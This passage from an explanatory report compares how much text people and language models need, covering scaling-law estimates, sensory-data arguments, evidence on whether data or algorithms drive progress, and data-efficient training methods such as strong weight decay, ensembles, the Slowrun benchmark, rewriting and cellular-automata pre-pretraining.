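A more basic problem is that sample efficiency only has meaning at a given level of performance, and Patel's ratio compares how many words people and models receive, not how much they learn. A leading model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and a hundred languages, and no person learns all of that from 200 million words. On a narrower test, the human advantage can nearly disappear. ELC-BERT matched Llama 2's score on English grammar after training on 100 million words, though it made hundreds of passes over them. But models trained on that much text did little better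 than guessing on tests of everyday knowledge. A single ratio therefore can't describe the human advantage, which is small for some skills and very large for others.

### Evolution and the size of the genome

Samuel Knoche argued the opposite in his essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), attributing most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A network usually starts from random parameters, whereas a person starts a new task already shaped by evolution and years of experience.

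Patel answers the argument that evolution was the human equivalent of pretraining by pointing out that its results must have reached each child through the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. The genome is smaller than he says. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so at 2 bits per letter it comes to 750 megabytes, and only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins.

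This rules out an inherited set of trained parameters, but not an inherited way of learning. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings for the brain and good loss functions, which are the measures of error that the brain tries to reduce. A learning bias can take very little information to encode and still greatly reduce the data needed. McCoy and Griffiths's network, for instance, needed about a tenth as many examples after it acquired a bias towards simple grammars.

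Evolution may well explain why people learn from so little, but a child who can learn a language from 200 million words because of an inherited bias is still a more efficient learner than a network that lacks the bias. Engineers who wanted to match the child would have to find that bias or something equally good.

### Years of experience before a new task

Much of the argument about earlier experience has been about driving. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less than Waymo's and Tesla's systems have needed. Knoche objects that the teenager is only fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining on the physical world.

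Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed with this objection in a reply to the essay but said he had been making a different point. He argued that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading books and exploring simulated worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. He concluded that the brain does something existing algorithms cannot, even with the same data.

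Knoche conceded that a few ideas were still missing but doubted that they would be exotic. He gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an algorithm that plans inside a learned model of its surroundings, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over a thousand times more memory than the computer in a current Tesla. So the two disagree more about how hard the gap will be to close than about whether it exists.

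For language, the BabyLM Challenge is something like the test Byrnes describes, and no known entry has yet matched people on grammar. That is good evidence of a real gap between people and models given the same number of words, although the models had no body and, in the main tracks, no pictures.

### Sight, hearing and the evidence from blind and deaf people

Counting sensory input could close the gap entirely or hardly at all, depending on the measure. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the waking hours of 18 years, that is nearly 4 × 10^15 bits. Storing 100 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10^15 bits, at 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one from a vocabulary of 131,000. By this measure, a young adult has received more data than a leading model.

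Most of those bits are repetitive, since one moment usually looks much like the next. Patel estimates a person's total at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, even with all the senses included. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 1,000 times as much data as a person, rather than 500,000 times.

Patel and Byrnes doubt that all this sensory data explains much about human intelligence, because people born without sight or hearing are about as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks, without having checked the figure closely, that vision supplies over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain. If so, people born blind miss nearly all of that data but lose little beyond what depends directly on seeing.

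gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes a similar point but adds an important qualification: deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, but do much worse on language tasks. For a comparison about language, the qualification matters more than the rule. It need not mean that sounds and pictures are essential, however. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so they miss years of language as well as sound. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words and still think as well as anyone. He gives no count, and someone who grows up among fluent signers may take in as much language as a hearing child.

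The evidence from blindness is clearer. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind learn what animals look like from language, and that their knowledge mostly agrees with that of sighted people, though it is weakest on colour. Like a language model, people born blind evidently learn a great deal about a visual subject from words alone, but they do so from far fewer words.

This makes the quantity of visual data an unlikely explanation for human efficiency, but other experience of the world could still explain it. Blind people handle objects, move around and hear what happens when something falls, and a modest amount of such experience might substitute for a lot of text. They can also ask questions. gwern notes that a learner who chooses its own examples can, in theory, need exponentially fewer of them, which could account for the whole gap. But he finds that the things children choose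 to explore do not look especially informative.

### Brain size and the scaling law

Larger networks reach a given loss with less text, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. The parameter count is a guess, because developers keep such figures secret. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times as big as the model.

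The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much text that would save. In L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, A/N^α is the loss from limited size and B/D^β the loss from limited text. Patel considers a compute-optimal model, one whose developers have divided a fixed amount of computation between size and text to get the lowest loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so at fixed computation, doubling the parameters means halving the text. At the best division, a slight shift either way gains nothing, which requires

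α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The loss from limited size is therefore β/α times the loss from limited text. If the number of parameters grows without limit, the loss from size disappears. The amount of text can then shrink until the loss from text has grown by a factor of 1 + β/α, which brings the total back to where it was. Because that loss varies as 1/D^β, the text shrinks by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

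With the 2022 constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.35 and 0.37, it is 7.0. The constants A and B cancel out, so the large uncertainty in B doesn't affect the result.

Leading models, however, are not compute-optimal. Patel and Han (2026) say in a later article, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, that developers overtrain them by up to 100 times because smaller models are cheaper to run. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, such a model has a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal text for the same computation. Its small size causes most of the avoidable loss, so making it larger would save much more text than it would for a compute-optimal model. The table shows by what factor making each model larger would reduce the text it needs for the same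 loss.

| Starting model | Change in size | 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times larger | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Compute-optimal | Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Overtrained 100 times | 20 times larger | 63 | 62 |
| Overtrained 100 times | Unlimited | 204 | 161 |

Patel's tenfold limit is therefore too low for the models he has in mind, but his conclusion still holds, since even a 204-fold saving would only reduce a 500,000-fold gap to about 2,500-fold. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 3.6 for a brain-sized network of 100 trillion parameters trained on one pass through 200 million tokens, compared with 1.96 for Chinchilla. The network would typically assign the right token a probability of under 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for Chinchilla.

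This is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. The brain has about 6,000 synapses for every parameter in the largest network that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and even their smallest training set had 25 times more text than a person encounters. Videau and colleagues found the formula least reliable at such extremes. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, and most of the brain's synapses serve purposes other than language.

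The formula also describes one family of networks, trained by one method on one kind of text, and predicts only how well they guess the next token. People are poor at that task, so a person's loss on web text would probably be much higher than Chinchilla's even though the person understands the text better. The calculation shows that size alone would not make standard training as efficient as a child, but it can't show how efficient a brain-sized network would be with a different training method or many passes over the same text.

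### New skills after pretraining

The size of the pretraining text would matter less if a pretrained model could then learn as quickly as a person. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion of Patel's post, one reader argued that learning from a prompt is the proper equivalent of human learning, because a model needs only a few examples and can learn a new programming language this way.

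Gemini's translations of Kalamang partly support this view. But a person who studies a language for a month can build on that knowledge the next month, whereas a model needs everything relevant in its prompt each time, and supplying it becomes harder as the skill grows.

To give a model a lasting skill, developers have to change its parameters, and Patel argues that this still takes an extraordinary amount of data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit experts to write examples for AI developers. They advertise for lawyers to draft merger documents and specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents. A person with a general education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and set out how to grade the results.

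Evolution and childhood experience cannot explain this inefficiency, because the model has already been pretrained. This is Patel's best argument, but he bases it on job listings and spending rather than measurements of how performance rises with the number of examples. On the narrow tasks mentioned earlier, fine-tuning had often brought most of its benefit by 5,000 examples. Developers may also be paying for reliability across thousands of unusual cases, which is more than they would expect from a new employee. The professionals who write the examples also had years of training.

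Patel also counts the model's own practice. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while in reinforcement learning a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. Those attempts use a lot of computation but only one external problem, so whether they count as data depends on what the count is for.

Byrnes drew this distinction with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other games by playing 40 million games against itself. Suppose later work showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could have simulated the rest internally. Byrnes said that would matter to an engineer short of data, but anyone comparing the program with a person should still care about the 40 million. People can't mentally replay experience on that scale, and they take in little new information while replaying it. The same objection applies to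 the daily replay in Raviv and colleagues' systems.

### Whether data or algorithms drive progress

Patel doubts that better algorithms are closing the gap with people. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, and that progress in sample efficiency is hard to see. As evidence, he cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but cannot copy its training methods that way. This evidence is weak, because a rival who trains on those answers benefits from whatever made the leading model good, including its algorithms.

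Patel and Han later produced better evidence from an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger ones filtered by trained classifiers. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, 10^19 operations, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

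The experiment separates the two causes cleanly, and the gains were mostly independent of each other. Its weakness is that it used small models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on junk, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many design improvements matter mainly because they let developers train large networks without the training breaking down. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 percent of the computation in small training runs but could make large ones four times as efficient. A test on small models, like Patel and Han's, would miss most of that gain.

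Anthropic's account appears to contradict Patel's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of the growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that better training methods can make models more capable with the same computation or less.

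But both accounts could be right, because Kaplan and McCandlish compare algorithms with computation, whereas Patel compares them with data. Better text filtering would count as data in Patel and Han's experiment, but it also gets more capability from the same computation, so Anthropic may well class it as an algorithm.

Saving computation also doesn't necessarily save data. A training run of 10^26 operations can process 100 trillion tokens if the network uses about 170 billion parameters on each one, since 6 × 170 billion × 100 trillion is roughly 10^26. A model can therefore use little computation for its ability and still train on half a million times as many words as a person encounters. A model can also use more computation to learn from less text, as ELC-BERT did by making many passes over the same text. Anthropic's low computation figures and falling loss therefore don't show how much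 text its models needed.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate better data from better algorithms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Figures in 机器之心's report support this. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Patel classes this kind of training as a way of making data, because the model produces many attempts and learns from those that pass a check, but it would be just as reasonable to call it a better algorithm.

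Public evidence doesn't show how much of the leading models' progress came from using data more efficiently, because the companies don't publish how much text they use. But small experiments, such as those with GPT-BERT in the BabyLM Challenge, show that such progress is possible.

### When inefficient training still pays

Patel thinks these systems can be useful despite the gap. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, since one lifetime is too short and one programmer can work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and run it in billions of sessions. If teaching it a skill cost 100 million dollars and people used that skill a billion times, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. "We can be ludicrously inefficient in training them", Patel writes, and still make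 a profit.

This works best for common tasks, which developers can cover with examples in advance. Patel expects more trouble with jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He considers software engineering one of these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to overcome this by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers work on sample efficiency.

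Paying experts to write thousands of examples also costs a developer more per user when the language has few speakers, as Kalamang does.

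## Training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing

Developers can buy more computing and expert examples, but nobody can quickly produce more ordinary human writing, which pretraining uses in far larger amounts. According to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. At those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing after five years, but only 16 percent more text.

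In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives 2026 as the year this will happen, and *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives 2028. If leading models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, as Patel estimates, their developers are close to the limit.

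Training text in most of the world's languages ran out long ago. Ways of getting more out of a fixed amount of text would help with languages such as Jinghpaw or Kalamang even if the supply of new English text lasted for decades.

### Repeating the text

The simplest use of spare computing is to train on the same text again. The first few passes through the text, or epochs, improve a network's predictions for both the training text and new text. After that, the network increasingly memorises particular sentences, and its predictions for new text get worse even though its training loss keeps falling. Researchers detect this overfitting by measuring the loss on text kept out of training, called the validation loss.

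In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. The validation loss fell to 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of the run.

Repeating text a few times causes little of this problem. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training for up to four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further epochs diminishes rapidly. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and text in equal proportion, so four times as much computing calls for twice as much text. With computing growing fourfold a year, the need for text doubles each year, and training for four epochs instead of one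 would delay a shortage by about two years.

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula assumes that extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. A newer formula, which Justin Lovelace and colleagues published in 2026 and Baron and colleagues build on, includes the harm:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

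U is the number of different tokens in the text and R the number of epochs, so UR is the total number of tokens processed. The first three terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. The last term, which has four more fitted constants (P, δ, γ and κ), is the extra loss from overfitting. This extra loss is zero for a single epoch, grows with the number of epochs and the size of the network, and shrinks with more text.

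### Stronger regularisation and many networks

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a language model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing. They first tried the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the network. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest validation loss with this recipe was 3.75.

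They then changed the weight decay. With weight decay, the training program shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a large value survives only if the text keeps pushing it back up. This discourages memorising and is a form of regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting. The usual setting is 0.1. The best settings here were 0.8 for the smallest network and 3.2 for the two largest, with 8 to 16 epochs. Larger networks now did better than smaller ones, and the loss followed

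L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. According to this formula, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues reached a still lower loss with an ensemble. They trained several networks separately on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss together than the 3.43 predicted for one infinitely large network. A possible reason, from earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the data, and separately trained networks come to rely on different ones. The ensemble worked best when each member was trained for about twice as many epochs as a network meant to be used alone, with half the weight decay, so that it overfitted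 a little more.

The researchers converted these losses into data savings by training models with the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimating how much text that recipe would need to match each loss.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Trained or extrapolated | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | Trained | 2.09 times as much |
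| One infinitely large network, strong weight decay | Extrapolated | 2.29 times |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large networks | Extrapolated | 5.17 times |

The headline figure of 5.17 is therefore a limit that no real system can reach, and Kim and colleagues achieved 3.75. Their baseline was fair because they had tuned its size, learning rate and number of epochs. The limit stayed above 5 at every amount of text they tested, and the fitted curves suggest it would stay about the same with more text. But leading models train on about 10,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments, and nobody has tried the recipe at that scale.

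An ensemble of eight networks also takes eight times as much computing to run as a single network. Kim and colleagues reduced this computing by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a better one. They generated new text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks, then trained a single network of that size on the new text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the single network's was 3.36, and the best loss for a network of the same size trained without distillation was 3.57. The single network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a network trained partly on text from one other network of its own size did about as well as the formula predicts for an infinitely large network.

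The gains also appeared on other tests. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics, the best ensemble scored about 9 percent higher on average than the best model trained without strong weight decay.

Kim and colleagues also tried repetition and ensembles on the existing 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3 to 30.6 percent with standard settings, to 35.8 with smaller batches and repeated text, and to 40.6 with an ensemble of eight models. Training once on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings gave 39.2. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, but smaller batches and repetition added about five points at 4 billion tokens and might have improved the full run too.

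### The Slowrun benchmark

Competitions to train language models usually reward speed. Slowrun, from the research company Q Labs, instead fixes the training text at 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and allows any amount of computing. The model with the lowest validation loss wins. Q Labs' March 2026 post *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

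In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain how the benchmark calculates such ratios. As a reference, the organisers trained nanochat, a small open-source language model, on different amounts of text. Its best validation loss was 4.732 with 100 million tokens, 3.126 with 800 million, 3.046 with a billion and 2.892 with 2 billion. To score an entry, they draw straight lines between these points to estimate how many tokens nanochat would have needed to reach the same loss, then divide that number by 100 million.

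In June, Mandal and colleagues used a baseline of eight networks, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 epochs. Its loss of 3.0476 lies almost at the billion-token point, or 996.5 million tokens, so its ratio is 9.96. Their new method, q0, gets many networks out of a few training runs:

1. A network trains in cycles of two epochs. Each cycle starts with large changes to the parameters and ends with small ones, and the program saves a copy of the network at the end.
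2. After the first eight cycles, the network also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token.
3. When training is over, the program uses a little text kept out of training to decide how much weight each copy should have in the combined prediction.

Training two networks for 64 cycles each produced 128 copies. The training took 256 epochs in total, the same as the baseline, but q0 had already matched the baseline after about 56. Without the second step, the final loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028. A larger run of 960 epochs reached a loss of 2.987.

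The table shows these losses as ratios, along with the losses from two ordinary training runs that Mandal and colleagues also report. The ratios for the ordinary runs are this report's own calculations from the same reference points.

| Trained on 100 million tokens | Validation loss | Equivalent text for nanochat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanochat | 4.732 | 100 million | 1 |
| One ordinary run, 1 epoch | 3.802 | 232 million | 2.3 |
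| One ordinary run, 4 epochs | 3.365 | 403 million | 4.0 |
| Eight networks, 32 epochs each | 3.048 | 996 million | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs | 3.003 | 1,196 million | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs | 2.987 | 1,287 million | 12.9 |

The ratio is high largely because the reference, nanochat, is weak. Mandal and colleagues' own network, trained once on the text in the ordinary way, is already 2.3 times as efficient as nanochat by this measure. If a reference built on their network kept that advantage at every amount of text, q0's best ratio would fall from 12.9 to 5.6. If the reference could also repeat its text four times, the ratio would fall to 3.2. Nanochat is probably less badly suited to a billion tokens than to 100 million, so these corrections may be too large. But the corrected ratios are close to the savings that Kim and colleagues measured against a well-tuned baseline, which are a better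 guide to what the methods can do.

Mandal and colleagues argue that q0's improvement is meaningful because it comes on top of an already strong ensemble. That is true of the 0.06 improvement in loss, but this improvement adds 2.9 to the ratio only because nanochat improves so slowly beyond a billion tokens. Results on multiple-choice tests also favor q0, though. The longest q0 run averaged 66.0 percent on the three tests Kim and colleagues used, and nanochat needed 1.6 billion tokens to match that.

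Later work involving Q Labs has focused on making such training predictable. In October, Baron and colleagues showed that an earlier recipe's loss on 100 million tokens reached a minimum of 3.35 with a modest amount of computing and rose with more, because the recipe kept the same weight decay at every scale. They used many small runs to work out how weight decay should change. It should be multiplied by about 1.6 when the number of epochs doubles, by 1.3 when the network doubles in size, and by just over half when the amount of text doubles. With these rules and ensembles, the loss kept falling as they added computing and dropped below 3.20. q0 reached a much lower loss, but with much larger networks.

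### Hidden tokens, reversed text and reused layers

Changing the text slightly in each epoch also slows memorising. The masked models in the BabyLM Challenge do this by hiding different words each time. Several studies have found that diffusion models, which also hide words, beat ordinary next-word models when both train repeatedly on a small amount of text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of this advantage came from weak regularisation in the next-word models. They trained both kinds of model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, diffusion had a loss of 3.60 and next-word prediction 3.88. With strong weight decay, diffusion lost its clear lead, at 3.48 against 3.42. The comparison is inexact because the diffusion figure is an upper limit on that model's true loss.

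Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained next-word models on each passage twice, once as written and once with some earlier tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The gain was five times larger for the biggest models than for the smallest, which presumably had less capacity to memorise.

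Chen and colleagues tried several changes on their model, which had overfitted after epoch 16 with a loss of 4.015. Hiding 15 percent of the tokens lowered the best loss to 3.910, while replacing them with random other tokens lowered it to 3.841, perhaps because the network had to identify which tokens were wrong. Reversing half of the passages, much the same method that Golovneva and colleagues used against the reversal curse, also gave 3.910. The best combination, which also had the model sometimes predict a token further ahead, reached 3.805 but still overfitted eventually. But Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, so stronger regularisation might have achieved part of this gain more simply, as it did for Xu and colleagues.

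Developers can also use more computing on each token without adding parameters that would help the network memorise its training text. A recursive transformer passes the text through the same layer repeatedly, while a standard one has different parameters in each layer. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained a recursive model with 27.6 million parameters on 10 million words. With 16 passes through its layer, it averaged 46.2 percent on tests of grammar, word prediction and knowledge about concepts, compared with 45.1 percent for the best standard model of any size. More than 16 passes made it slightly worse. With 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters beat a standard one with 1.2 billion, though the recursive model used much more computing. The gains are small, but they may combine with those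 from other methods, since q0's networks also pass the text through ten of their layers five times.

### Rewriting the same documents

A language model can turn a fixed set of documents into a larger one by rewriting them. EntiGraph did this with a few books' worth of text to help a model remember the contents. In general pretraining, if the rewriting model has trained on trillions of other tokens, its rewrites may include knowledge that the original documents do not contain, so the text is no longer really fixed.

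Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran both versions of the experiment. In the strict version, the only text available was 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained a model on these pages, had it rewrite them as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best model trained on the originals alone. At the largest size, training only on the originals stopped helping after three epochs.

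Apart from the instructions and the four formats that the researchers chose, everything in the rewrites can only have come from the 5 billion tokens. The benefit must therefore come from learning more from the same text, as it does when Kim and colleagues' networks learn from text written by a network of their own size. Roberts and colleagues report the benefit as a fall in loss rather than a saving of text, so it is hard to compare with the other methods. Rewriting also takes a lot of computing, because producing a rewritten token takes about two-thirds as much computing as training on it when the two models are the same size.

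The looser version used rewrites by SmolLM2, a small public model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The best share of rewrites in the training text rose from under 10 percent for the smallest training runs to 32 percent for the largest. With that share, a model with 22 billion parameters had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character), compared with 1.061 without rewrites and 0.972 for SmolLM2. It beat SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, so a model can learn from rewrites without being limited to the rewriter's ability. But this result also depends on the 11 trillion tokens used to train SmolLM2.

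### Training first on patterns that are not language

Computers can generate unlimited amounts of structured data that contain no natural language. Some researchers train a network briefly on such data before training it on text, a stage called pre-pretraining. They hope to give the network a useful inductive bias, as McCoy and Griffiths did with formal languages.

Lee and colleagues used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each grid was 12 by 12, and each cell held one of ten symbols. The rule was a small network with random parameters, which set each cell's next symbol based on the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers turned each block of four cells into a token and wrote out the successive grids as one long sequence. Every sequence followed a different rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out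 the rule from the earlier grids, which is a kind of in-context learning.

After training on 164 million of these tokens, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned English faster. In the largest experiment, with 98 billion tokens of text, perplexity (another way of expressing loss) was 6 percent lower, which means a loss about 0.06 lower. The model matched an ordinary model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

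Two papers from autumn 2026 give reasons for doubt. In September, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested automata and an older kind of pre-pretraining data, sequences of nested or interleaved brackets. With 3-billion-parameter models, automata raised the average score on ten general tests by 1.2 points, and brackets raised it by 1.3. On one mixture of training text, a model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while a model that did not scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Starting with brackets thus saved at least 21 billion tokens for about 1 percent more computing.

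The researchers doubted the usual explanation, that brackets teach a network about the nested structure of sentences. Starting with brackets steadily improved scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text. It more reliably helped models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Automata and brackets both require a model to find a particular earlier place in a sequence, and that skill seems to be what carries over to language. Starting with a task that required remembering only which symbols had appeared, not where, lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

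In the October paper, Stern and colleagues question the gain itself. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with 400 million parameters and 9 billion tokens of text, and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. Then they changed the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9 percent, and automata no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had also restarted the training schedule between the two stages in their comparison with real text. Stern and colleagues found that this restart makes real text look worse as a first stage than it is.

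Repeating 100 million tokens of English was a better use of computing than pre-pretraining on automata, brackets or a third kind of artificial data, which never gave a lower loss for the same total computing. Models also quickly lost the ability to predict the artificial sequences once they moved on to English. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' English.

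This is stronger evidence than the September paper's because Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting parameters, although Stern and colleagues used smaller models. Stern and colleagues also tested a case more relevant to someone with little text and plenty of computing, in which they gave the artificial data extra computing instead of taking it from the English. Both automata and brackets then lowered the loss with 50 and 100 million tokens of English, even against the best starting parameters, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. Training on artificial data first might therefore help with low-resource languages, but *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tried brackets before text in English and five other European languages, found that they do not always help.

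### How much of the human advantage this recovers

These savings are all far smaller than the estimated difference between how much text people and leading models learn from. If a model trains on 500,000 times as many words as a person encounters, a 5.17-fold saving would reduce that ratio to about 97,000, and even Slowrun's 12.9-fold saving would only reduce it to about 39,000. The savings cannot simply be multiplied together, because weight decay, hidden tokens and ensembles all work partly by preventing the same overfitting.

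Loss is also a poor measure of what a person learns from language, since a method can lower it without making a model more like a person. The best model depends on the ability being tested. Gülbahar and colleagues found that larger standard models soon stopped improving on BLiMP but kept improving on questions about the properties of concepts. GPT-BERT had already come close to human scores on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, but the longest q0 run answered only 49 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice school science questions.

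The methods also use less text by using far more computing. q0 made 960 passes over 100 million tokens of text, processing 96 billion tokens in total, several hundred times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood.
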